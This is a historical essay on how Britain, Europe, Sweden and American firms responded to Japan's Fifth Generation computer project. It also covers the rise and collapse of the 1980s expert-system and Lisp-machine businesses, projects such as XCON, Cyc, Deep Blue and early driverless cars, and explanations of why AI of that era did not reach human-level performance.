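Britain's Department of Industry sent a mission of academics, civil servants and business people to the Tokyo conference in October 1981. Japan had invited Britain to take part in its Fifth Generation computer project, and the mission explored the possibility. But talks then under way between the British computer maker ICL and Fujitsu suggested that collaboration would work only in narrow areas that individual companies agreed on. The British decided they would do better to imitate the Japanese approach instead.

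The British programme had more than one origin. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with 61 people, traces it to "Swindon and Tokyo". The Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, was based in Swindon. Participants at a workshop in Abingdon were discussing a proposed programme by January 1982. According to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates, the industry minister John Butcher told the House of Commons in July that Britain supported fifth-generation subjects "in a rather fragmentary way", and that he had therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey, the senior technical director of British Telecom.

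The committee reported that September, and the government accepted most of its proposals on 28 April 1983. Hansard (1983) gives the planned cost as £350 million over five years. Universities would do £50 million of the work at public expense, and companies would do the other £300 million and pay for half of it. The government's share was about £200 million, with £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million from the research council and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence. The committee had wanted a 90 per cent subsidy for some industrial projects, which would have raised the public share to about £234 million, but ministers thought companies that paid only a tenth of the cost might not care enough about the results. The departments had to find the money within their existing budgets.

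At about $1.50 to the pound, the full £350 million roughly matches Garvey's figure of $500 million. The public share was about $300 million over five years, while MITI spent about $327 million on its project over eleven years. Britain therefore planned to spend public money about twice as fast as Japan did, though on a wider range of technology. Parliament did not know this. When Lord Avebury asked how much Japan was spending, the minister, Lord Trefgarne, said he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial". MITI had spent ¥0.4 billion, less than $2 million, in 1982.

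Lord Avebury also asked about working with the Japanese on particular projects. Lord Trefgarne did not rule this out for the future, but the government had no plans for it.

The decision was remarkable for Margaret Thatcher's government, which wanted the state to interfere less in industry. Sir Keith Joseph, one of her closest allies, had argued in 1978 that governments could not pick winners and that losers wasted public money. In 1982 he sat in the Cabinet that considered the Alvey proposals. A Labour peer welcomed the government's "conversion". Japan and the industry's lobbying do not fully explain the change, because in 1980 ministers had already begun a partial shift towards what they called "constructive intervention".

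A small directorate in the Department of Industry ran the programme. Its director was Brian Oakley, a former secretary of the research council, and many of its staff came from companies. The programme covered software engineering, chips, "man-machine interfaces" and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", its name for AI. Man-machine interfaces also included work on speech and language, so it is hard to give one figure for AI's share. Keliher reports that the government put more than £70 million into application-specific chips between 1983 and 1987. If all of that came from Alvey funds, it was over a third of the programme's public money, which suggests that AI was a minority interest.

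The programme differed from Japan's in content too, as the government had copied the idea of a national programme more closely than the technical approach. In a debate in January 1984, the physicist Lord Flowers called Alvey a "direct response" to the Japanese plans but complained that it neglected declarative languages, such as Prolog, except in its AI part (Hansard, 1984). These languages were central to the Japanese project, and he believed that Britain was ahead in them.

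By the end of 1986, the directorate had committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 firms. Some early projects were ambitious. ICL worked with the social security department on ways to help the public deal with complicated legislation. Plessey wanted to build a word processor controlled entirely by voice, and a subsidiary of BP studied an intelligent alarm system that newspapers called a "super brain".

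Keliher harshly criticised the programme, concluding that companies had dominated the decisions because officials lacked technical knowledge, and that large defence and telecommunications firms had benefited most. His thesis appeared before the programme had finished, so it is better evidence of how people made the decisions than of what the research achieved. The National Audit Office assessed the programme's value for money in *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), and the sponsors commissioned Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991).

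Oakley, the programme's director, accepted in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact had apparently been "less than optimal", though it had trained skilled people and improved cooperation between industry and universities. He argued that paying for research was not enough to create a high-technology industry. Lord Flowers had seen this problem at the start, when he warned that the programme concentrated on producing technology and did too little to develop customers for it. ICOT had much the same problem. According to Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*, a later British committee responded by proposing a bigger programme, with $800 million for further research and $700 million for applications.

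### ESPRIT and the Swedish institute

The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, was broader still. It began with a pilot phase in 1983 and continued through a series of programmes until 1998. Companies and universities from different countries worked on joint projects in AI, chips, document standards, software and many other subjects. One AI project, which started in 1988, produced four prototype systems, each in a different language, that could hold limited conversations over the telephone. Another compared machine-learning methods for classifying data. Some researchers in both ESPRIT and Alvey worked on proving that software was correct.

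The cost is uncertain. Garvey gives $1.5 billion, but the Earl of Bessborough, opening the debate in January 1984, put the planned main phases at about $1.3 billion, according to Hansard. Both figures may come from the same budget, because the Community kept its accounts in a unit then worth less than a dollar. Bessborough also mentioned problems with the Community's budget, and Lord Flowers regretted a recent lack of progress, so the main programme was not yet secure.

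Sweden's response was smaller but technically much closer to Japan's project. In 1985 the telecommunications company Ericsson and the state telephone authority led the founding of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS), in cooperation with the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They were reacting to ICOT, and one of the institute's first projects dealt with running Prolog on parallel machines. In its first year the institute also began to develop SICStus Prolog, a version of the language for ordinary computers. By about 1991 people were using SICStus for problems that require finding values that satisfy many conditions at once, such as scheduling. Because the small institute had no commitment to special hardware, it could pursue the useful part of the Japanese idea without the expensive machines.

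### Who reacted to whom?

Garvey describes a chain of reactions from Japan's project through MCC and Strategic Computing to ESPRIT, and gives the 1983 book a central place in it. He says the book made the Japanese project look like a threat and that the United States answered within months, but the dates support only part of this account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | Japan presents its project in Tokyo; a British mission attends |
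| January 1982 | British researchers and officials discuss a programme at Abingdon |
| April 1982 | ICOT opens |
| July 1982 | A British minister announces that he has appointed the Alvey committee |
| Before the 1983 book | American companies form MCC |
| April 1983 | Britain approves the Alvey Programme; British firms are already taking part in ESPRIT |
| 1983 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck publish *The Fifth Generation* |
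| By the end of 1983 | DARPA has its Strategic Computing programme |
| 1984 | Alvey announces its first major collaborative project; ESPRIT's main phase is due to start |
| 1985 | Swedish companies and public bodies found SICS |

The evidence for Japanese influence on Alvey is strong. In its statement of April 1983, the government gave foreign competition as the reason for the programme, and Lord Trefgarne told peers that Britain had to respond to a "major national initiative" by Japan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book cannot have caused the British response. It cited Britain and France as countries that had already recognised the wisdom of Japan's plan, so the British response became part of the case for an American one.

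People at the time also saw MCC as a response to Japan. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Garvey quotes, called it the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project. But companies had formed MCC before the book appeared. Feigenbaum began touring American universities soon after the Tokyo conference, so he may have influenced some of the people involved, but showing that he did would require other evidence.

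Strategic Computing is the only one of these programmes that the book could have influenced before launch. The idea cannot have come from the book, because the Pentagon official quoted in it was already thinking about a defence version of the project. But the book may well have made it easier to ask for a large budget. Its criticism that the United States had no national plan was soon out of date, though the magazine version still included it in August 1984.

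ESPRIT did not begin as a reply to Strategic Computing. British companies were taking part by April 1983, and Keliher discusses its founding members in his chapter on the years before 1982. When Bessborough described the competition facing Britain in a January 1984 speech, he mentioned Japan's project and American tax incentives for research, but not Strategic Computing.

The Soviet Union and China also had programmes, but Garvey's chain includes neither country. China's 863 programme started in 1986, too late to have prompted any of the programmes in the table.

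The dates fit several separate reactions to Japan's announcement better than a chain in which each programme set off the next. Britain had appointed a committee within nine months of the Tokyo conference, and some American companies acted before DARPA did. In each country, people who already wanted money for computing research could use the announcement to ask for it. Later accounts often simplify these events into a contest between two countries. Donahue, for example, writes that Japan set out to overtake the American computer industry and that the United States "followed suit" with Strategic Computing, which leaves out Britain and the companies that acted before DARPA.

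## What did companies and universities compete for?

Companies competed for customers and investors, and universities for grants and staff. Few of them needed a machine with general abilities to get these. XCON, the expert system that did most to open the market, could do only one clerical task, which was checking orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology.

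### XCON

DEC let its customers choose their own parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components out of some 420 on offer. Somebody had to work out what the customer had forgotten to order, which cabinet each part would go in and which cables would connect them. DEC had tried to write conventional programs for this and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University spent several days there in December 1978 learning the task, then wrote a prototype with about 250 rules. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), translates one of them into English. Slightly simplified, it runs:

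- IF the program is fitting modules into a box AND the next module is one that connects terminals AND the box has enough free slots of the right type AND the module has no panel space yet, THEN check for panel space.

Like the plant diagnosis program described earlier, XCON worked forward from the facts, in this case the customer's order. Configuring a system took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each. Searching every route would have been hopeless, for the reason Lighthill had given. McDermott found that the program didn't need to search, because with enough knowledge at each step it could choose correctly the first time. This worked because there was always an order of assembly in which later parts never forced a change to earlier ones. Few tasks have this property, so XCON's success was weaker evidence for expert systems in general than many buyers supposed.

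In the autumn of 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than staff normally worked out, and DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. Between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. McDermott says the reports divided fairly evenly among five causes, two of which (wrong input and mistaken complaints) were not the program's fault, so the program was at fault in about a quarter of orders. DEC had hoped for fewer than one in ten.

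The program improved as DEC added rules. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland repeat DEC's claim of about $40 million. The lower figure is roughly $2,000 an order, which is believable for such expensive machines. But DEC also sold computers and software to people who wanted to build expert systems, so it had a reason to overstate the savings.

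Maintaining the rules was expensive. By the end of 1980 DEC had 12 people looking after the program, which grew to 6,200 rules within seven years. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the most serious drawback of the approach, and reports DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed every year. If half the rules changed each year, that meant about a dozen changes every working day. DEC eventually designed a new rule language for XCON's successor, mainly to make the new system easier to change.

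### The expert system companies

Edward Feigenbaum and other Stanford researchers founded two of the best-known software firms, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. IntelliCorp began in 1980 by selling programs for genetic engineering, but there were too few laboratories to buy them, so it turned to a general expert system shell called KEE. About twenty researchers founded Teknowledge in 1981. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on these companies, gives early prices of $60,000 for KEE and $12,000 for Teknowledge's cheaper shell, M.1. Corporate customers responded poorly when salesmen demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose wine to go with a meal.

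The market for expert system software was small but growing quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office* reported in 1986 that sales had reached $74 million the previous year, and quoted a forecast of $810 million for 1990. IntelliCorp had annual revenue of $18.6 million and Teknowledge $14.6 million. Investors valued Teknowledge at about 100 times its yearly profit.

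Large manufacturers bought stakes in artificial intelligence companies. General Motors paid $3 million for 11 per cent of Teknowledge, while Ford put about $14 million into a rival, Inference, and a similar amount into Carnegie Group, a company with ties to Carnegie Mellon. Teknowledge's chief executive said his investors got "a window on this new technology". For a car company, such a stake was a cheap precaution against a competitor learning to use the technology first.

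Some customers did well. Inference built a program that helped American Express decide whether to approve unusual card purchases, and Phillips reports that the productivity savings alone gave a return of 45 to 67 per cent a year. But vendors had to do a lot of the work. IntelliCorp's engineers built or helped closely with most of the successful KEE applications, because customers found learning to write rules much harder than the company had expected. In the second half of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter.

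### Lisp machines

KEE and many similar programs were written in Lisp, the usual language of American AI researchers. Lisp treats both programs and data as lists that can grow while the program is running, which is convenient for symbolic reasoning but was awkward for the computers of the 1970s. The machine that most AI laboratories used, DEC's PDP-10, stored each memory address in 18 bits, so a program could refer to only 262,144 locations. Researchers at MIT's AI Laboratory therefore built a computer designed to run Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces a comparison in which one small program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on MIT's machine.

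Two companies formed in 1980 to sell these machines. Richard Greenblatt, one of the designers, founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and wanted to fund its growth from profits. Most of his colleagues joined Symbolics, which took venture capital early and pulled ahead. Phillips estimates the market in 1986 at $200 million, of which Symbolics had 58 per cent, LMI 13, Texas Instruments 12 and Xerox 9. By that estimate, Symbolics alone sold more than the whole expert system software industry had in 1985.

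The fall was quick. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those for Symbolics come from Graylin and colleagues, and those for Teknowledge come from the Los Angeles Times, Tech Monitor and Phillips.

| Revenue | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics, products | 101.6 | 82.1 | 55.6 |
| Symbolics, services | 12.6 | 21.6 | 25.5 |
| Teknowledge | 14.6 | about 20.5 | 14 |

Symbolics had 880 employees in May 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). It laid off 160 people in January 1987, and a year later it was cutting a tenth of its remaining 730. LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987. The industry analyst Jeffcoate (1988) described a "terrible period" in which all four leading American software firms had lost money and cut staff.

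### Why the market collapsed

As in Japan, ordinary computers, such as the workstations Sun sold to all kinds of engineers, improved faster than specialized ones. Phillips says by the mid-1980s a Symbolics machine was still much better for Lisp than a Sun but cost about twice as much. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but this was not enough to keep it competitive.

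The software companies made things worse for the hardware companies. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for C, which ran on almost any computer, and others followed. Tech Monitor called this rush a "body blow" to Symbolics. Moving to cheaper machines also exposed the software firms to competitors with lower prices. Tech Monitor reported that one such competitor sold a shell for $99, and that by early 1988 Teknowledge was losing $6.7 million in a quarter on sales of $3.8 million.

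Phillips and Graylin and colleagues put much of the blame on bad management, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Symbolics signed ten-year leases on new offices in 1986. Its engineers designed machines for people like themselves, and one industry newsletter said there were probably more Lisp machines than experienced Lisp programmers. But Texas Instruments and Xerox had experienced managers, and their Lisp machines were also selling slowly, according to a 1988 trade article that Horton (1988) reposted to an online discussion group. Because such different companies had trouble at the same time, the market is a better explanation than management.

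Government money is harder to assess. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, recalled that many of its machines went to researchers paid through the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Phillips argues that government sponsorship had also created an artificial market for software tools, and that official interest waned early in 1987. Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics' decline to the end of Star Wars, but that programme lasted until 1993. Federal spending on AI research was also far higher in 1988 than in 1984, so a general shortage of public money doesn't explain much. Military buyers may have switched to Sun workstations because they were cheaper.

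The collapse hurt the sellers more than the technology. Tech Monitor reported that one IntelliCorp manager remembered an "AI winter of 1987" followed by something of a boom the next year. The company made its last profit, almost $1 million, in 1989. By then customers were running several hundred medium-sized and large expert systems and several thousand small ones. These programs were useful, but they could not justify the sellers' 1986 share prices.

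### MCC and Cyc

American computer and chip makers formed MCC, a research consortium, in late 1982 so that they could cooperate to compete with Japan. William Norris of Control Data had urged them to do it. The early members included DEC, Honeywell, Motorola, NCR, RCA and Sperry, but not IBM, the largest American computer maker. MCC's first chief executive was Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency. Rivals who did research together risked breaking antitrust law, and Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984.

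Each member bought a share in MCC and then chose which research programmes to pay for. The companies that paid for a programme had first rights to its results. The main subjects were chip packaging, software engineering, computer-aided design and advanced computer architecture, which included AI. MCC, based in Austin, Texas, was reportedly the largest single customer of both Symbolics and LMI, so the fear of Japan also supported the Lisp machine market. Members did not always offer MCC their best researchers, and Inman turned down many of the people they offered and recruited outside.

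MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began there in 1984. Lenat, a co-founder of Teknowledge, thought expert systems failed because they contained no knowledge outside their specialty. In his favourite example, a program for skin diseases is given a description of a rusty old car and diagnoses measles. He proposed to write down the everyday knowledge that the program lacked, such as that a car is not alive, that only living things catch diseases, and that a person cannot be in two places at once. His staff would write millions of these statements by hand in a logical language so that Cyc could draw inferences from them.

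Lenat expected that after about ten years of work, by the mid-1990s, Cyc would know enough to read ordinary text and so acquire most further knowledge without a person typing it in. In 1995 he reported that a "person-century" of effort had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten statements. But Cyc could not learn from books as he had planned, and people went on adding knowledge by hand for decades.

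It was also hard to tell how much Cyc understood. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, saw a demonstration in 1994 in which the program was asked for a picture of someone relaxing and found one of men in beachwear with surfboards. People had already described the picture in Cyc's own language, and the program inferred the connection from that description. Pratt had brought a list of more than a hundred everyday questions but could try very few of them. The number of statements in Cyc, like the number of LIPS, was a better measure of the builders' work than of the system's usefulness.

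Lenat moved Cyc from MCC to a new company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MCC's board voted to dissolve the consortium in 2000, long after concern about the Fifth Generation had faded.

### Deep Blue

IBM competed in chess. In 1989 it hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had built a strong chess computer as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, and the machine they developed at IBM became Deep Blue. It combined an evaluation function, which scored positions, with a search, which looked ahead to find positions to score. The score depended on the pieces on each side and about 8,000 other features, such as the safety of the king.

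Suppose White is considering two moves. A quiet move leads to an even position whatever Black does, so it scores 0. The other move captures a pawn, worth 1 point, but the first reply the computer examines captures a knight, worth 3, for a score of −2. Black may have thirty other replies, but the computer can ignore them because the quiet move is already better for White than −2. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer.

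With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead for each side without pruning means examining 35<sup>12</sup> final positions, or more than three billion billion. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, that would take over 500 years. Examining the moves in the ideal order lets pruning reduce the number to under four billion, which takes less than 20 seconds. Real searches fall short of the ideal, and Deep Blue also followed forcing lines much further, so it typically took about three minutes to reach that basic depth.

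The version of Deep Blue that played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996 examined about 100 million positions a second. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2. IBM's team then designed new chips with a better evaluation function, which they refined with advice from grandmasters, and roughly doubled the machine's top speed to 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue won the second match, in New York in May 1997, by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Its designers later reported that it had averaged 126 million positions a second during that match. The result did not prove that the machine was the better player, because the margin was only one game and IBM declined a rematch. Later programs running on ordinary computers did prove stronger than the best human players.

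Deep Blue performed somewhat above human level, but only at chess. Its 480 special chips could only generate chess moves and evaluate chess positions. Chess is also well suited to search, because a program has the full position, a complete list of legal moves and an agreed definition of winning. Somebody deciding how to comfort a friend has none of these. John McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. This is a fair criticism of computer chess as science, but IBM got a great deal of publicity from Deep Blue.

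### Grants and staff

American universities depended heavily on DARPA for funding. According to the National Research Council, between the 1960s and the 1990s the agency shifted its support from basic research at a few centres towards applied work with military uses. Researchers therefore had to show how their ideas could help a pilot or a ship, and under Strategic Computing they competed with industrial contractors for the money. Some commercial work depended on DARPA too. DEC paid for XCON, but McDermott wrote it in a programming language that DARPA had funded.

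In Britain, much of the Alvey Programme's money for universities was for joint work with companies, so having an industrial partner helped a university win funding almost as much as having a good idea.

Universities were also losing people to the companies they had helped to create. Phillips writes that fourteen programmers from MIT's AI Laboratory joined Symbolics. At first, Symbolics paid their salaries while they kept using the laboratory's computers, and in return it let the laboratory use its software for free. Relations then became "rocky", according to the Computer History Museum's *Symbolics advertisement*. Richard Stallman, who stayed at the laboratory, spent much of 1982 and 1983 writing his own versions of Symbolics' improvements so that LMI could have them too. He then left to start the free software movement.

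A few researchers refused military money, though this sometimes hurt their work. Benjamin Kuipers had written his MIT doctorate on how people form mental maps of places. He later explained that in 1978 the only agency interested in funding more of this research wanted missiles that could find their way to a target, so he switched to studying medical reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher on neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military funds. Others went to MCC, which for years accepted no government money. I know of no count of such refusals, but they were probably rare, since most people in the field had no other source for that much money.

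### The Turing Institute

The Turing Institute in Glasgow tried to support itself through contracts with many different organizations. Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war and led AI research at Edinburgh, founded it in 1983 with Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett. It worked closely with Strathclyde University and had support from the Scottish Development Agency. Under the Alvey programme, companies including IBM, Shell and British Airways sent staff there to learn how to build AI applications.

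The institute specialised in deriving rules from examples, an alternative to the slow interviews that expert systems required. For one contract, it used a program to derive rules for landing the Space Shuttle automatically from examples produced by a NASA simulator. Similar work for Westinghouse improved the efficiency of a nuclear power plant and brought in money for research on robots. The institute also took part in ESPRIT and worked for the US Office of Naval Research.

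This variety kept the institute independent of any one sponsor but did not give it a secure income. It was in financial difficulty from 1989 and closed in 1994, while MPs asked questions in the House of Commons and its scientists argued bitterly with the development agency.

### Driverless cars in Munich

The main industrial backers of Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, were carmakers. In 1987 his five-tonne Mercedes van drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. Carnegie Mellon's DARPA-funded Navlab was working on the same problem in the United States.

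The computers of the time were far too slow to analyse a whole video picture many times a second, so Dickmanns's program examined only small areas of each picture. It kept a mathematical model of the road and the van's motion, and used it to predict where the lane markings should appear in the next picture. It then looked only around those places and used the difference between the predicted and observed positions to correct the model. If a marking appeared slightly to the left of its predicted position, the road was bending or the van was drifting, and the program adjusted the steering.

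European carmakers set up PROMETHEUS, a research programme on safer and more efficient traffic that ran from 1987 to 1995 and cost the equivalent of about €749 million. According to Dickmanns, the carmakers first considered guiding cars with cables buried in the road, and the van's success helped persuade them to use cameras. In October 1994 two Mercedes saloons fitted with his group's vision system drove more than 1,000 kilometres in ordinary traffic on motorways near Paris, changing lanes and reaching 130 kilometres an hour, with people on board to take over if necessary.

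The next year one of the cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back, about 1,700 kilometres. It drove itself for about 95 per cent of the way and exceeded 175 kilometres an hour on the autobahn. Its longest stretch without help was 158 kilometres, but the average was about nine, so at 120 kilometres an hour the driver would have had to step in every four or five minutes. The carmakers chose to sell something more modest, and at the end of the decade Mercedes-Benz introduced a cruise control that used radar to keep its distance from the car in front.

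## Why did no one reach human-level performance?

Any explanation has to account for the successes as well as the failures. Strategic Computing is the best test, because one agency paid for four kinds of AI at the same time. According to Roland and Shiman, its speech programs exceeded the original plan's targets, recognising 10,000 words from any speaker in moderate background noise. Its programs for understanding written English also did better than planned. DARPA got useful expert systems, but not the general-purpose one it wanted, and computer vision fell furthest short. None of this came near human-level performance across most tasks. Even the language work was meant for narrow exchanges, such as an admiral asking how far his ships could sail on their remaining fuel.

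### Getting knowledge into the machine

Interviewing specialists and writing down their rules was slow. The MYCIN team needed twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, or about one rule per person every two weeks. Strategic Computing's planners wanted systems with 30,000 rules, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at MYCIN's rate. Later teams worked faster, but they also had to keep the rules up to date. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

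Experts often could not explain how they reached their judgements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that most of the knowledge people had put into words was in ordinary text, which no program could turn into formal statements on a useful scale. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that rules also dealt badly with uncertainty. If one symptom makes an infection more likely and a test result makes it less likely, a program needs some way to combine the two. Designers of early expert systems chose the numbers for this more or less arbitrarily. In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a sounder method based on probability theory.

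The labor required doesn't alone explain the failure, though, because Cyc's builders kept doing the work. Lenat estimated at the start that it would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, by Haigh's account, but it still did not become the system Lenat had planned, which would teach itself by reading.

Two sentences that language researchers used in the 1970s illustrate the common sense that programs lacked: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Readers know that "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second because fruit flies exist and time flies don't. A programmer can add that fact by hand, but other sentences will depend on other facts.

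Researchers could hide the problem by choosing a small enough world. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, discussed a table of coloured blocks in impressively natural English. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even about blocks. A program like this is brittle because, as *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) explains, it has nothing to fall back on when a question goes beyond its subject.

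*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) says that both the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing ran into brittleness and a lack of generality. This describes the American programme well but fits Japan's less well, since ICOT met most of its engineering targets and barely attempted common sense.

### The growth of search

Even in everyday problems, Lighthill's combinatorial explosion prevents a program with little knowledge from trying all the possibilities. Suppose a delivery van has ten stops and a program looks for the shortest route by testing every order. It has ten choices for the first stop, nine for the second, eight for the third and so on, which makes about 3.6 million orders.

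| Stops | Possible orders | Time at a million orders a second | Time at a billion orders a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 seconds | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 77,000 years | 77 years |

A computer a thousand times faster helps a lot in planning a van's route with 15 stops but hardly matters with 20. A robot planning an ordinary morning has many more than 20 actions to put in order, and unlike the van's route planner, it doesn't have a complete list of them.

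A program can avoid much of this search by using knowledge about the problem. For example, if the driver always goes to the nearest remaining stop, a program can plan 20 stops by looking at 210 distances. The route will usually be tolerable but occasionally bad. XCON avoided search through detailed knowledge of computer parts, and Deep Blue reduced it by pruning. The growth of search therefore explains why general reasoning programs failed and why researchers in the 1970s turned to collecting knowledge, although they then faced the earlier problem of how to get that knowledge into a program.

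### Why seeing was harder than reasoning

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec thought the field had misjudged which abilities were difficult. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition that people do slowly and with effort. People assume that algebra is harder than recognising a chair because they notice only the effort of algebra.

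DARPA's experimental self-driving vehicle is strong evidence for his view. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, quotes their account of how its vision system was confused by tree shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles, and low autumn sun glittering on the pebbles in the tarmac. A program that found the edge of the road one day could fail to find it the next.

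Speech is also a form of perception, but the speech programs beat their targets, probably for two reasons. First, speech is a single stream of sound, and DARPA's researchers could divide English into 48 basic sounds plus silence. Nobody has a comparable set of basic units for roads. Second, speech programs could learn from examples. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but a program needs no information about their meaning to choose correctly between them. It can count word pairs in a large body of text, where "turn right" appears often and "turn write" almost never.

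### The Dreyfus brothers and Rodney Brooks

Some critics thought the whole approach was mistaken. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that rules are what beginners use. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has given. With practice the driver starts to listen to the engine, then to judge whole situations, and eventually changes gear without thinking. If an interviewer asks an expert for rules, the expert remembers the ones that beginners learn. The brothers concluded that an expert system built from those answers would be competent at best, however many rules it contained.

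The Dreyfuses backed this up with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second. He still played at least as well as his opponent. They concluded that he could not have been working out his moves by conscious analysis. That seems right, but one player is thin evidence, and his brain may have been following rules he was unaware of.

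But MYCIN, a program made of rules, could match experts on a narrow task where the relevant facts were easy to list. In a test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had recommended them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations, and between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of those from each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion without anything like Kaplan's intuition.

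The Dreyfuses were much closer to the truth about extending the method. In the early 1990s Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, wrote that for real experts the programs were little more than "sophisticated reminding lists", a judgement Roland and Shiman quote. Feigenbaum himself conceded that the first generation had been narrow and brittle.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, responded to the difficulty of perception by leaving out the central model of the world. Earlier robots had used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a course of action within the model, and then tried to carry out the plan. Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviour, each connected directly to sensors and motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places to explore. If someone put a chair in the way, the robot had no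 map to update, and the lowest layer steered it around the chair.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he defended this by comparing how long different abilities took to evolve. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but expert knowledge in the modern sense is only a few hundred years old. He inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and survive. He therefore argued that AI researchers should start by building complete artificial insects and work up to more intelligent systems. He complained that the field had instead made "a retreat into specialized subproblems" (quoted by Haigh in *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM).

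Brooks's approach worked for insect-level abilities. By the early 2000s, millions of robot vacuum cleaners from iRobot, the company he founded with his students, were navigating people's homes. But nobody reached human-level abilities by adding more layers. The programs that eventually held a fluent conversation had learned from text and had no bodies. This casts doubt on his claim about the order in which the abilities had to come, though it doesn't show that a machine could learn all human abilities that way.

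### Computing power and learning

Moravec also estimated how much computing a brain does, most fully in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, because researchers understood it fairly well and had written programs that did similar work:

1. The retina reports on about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one region.
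3. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion.

The last step is rough, since it assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and other estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more. But the gap between computers and the brain in the 1980s was far larger than that. A VAX-11/780, a common laboratory computer, executed about a million instructions a second. It would have needed about 17 minutes to do one second of a retina's work, and by Moravec's figures it had a hundred-millionth of a brain's power. DARPA originally planned to run programs for three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions a second by 1992, which would still have been only a hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

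In speech recognition, researchers had a good method long before computers were fast enough to make it practical. James and Janet Baker developed their statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s. By 1984, IBM had a system that used a similar approach and had a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. The Bakers did not sell a program for continuous dictation until 1997, when ordinary desktop computers had become fast enough to run it.

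Other methods could make little use of extra speed. Roland and Shiman report that computer vision benefited least from more powerful computers, which could process images but had no adequate program for interpreting them. A faster computer applied an expert system's rules sooner but added no new ones. Progress therefore needed methods that improved with more computing and more data.

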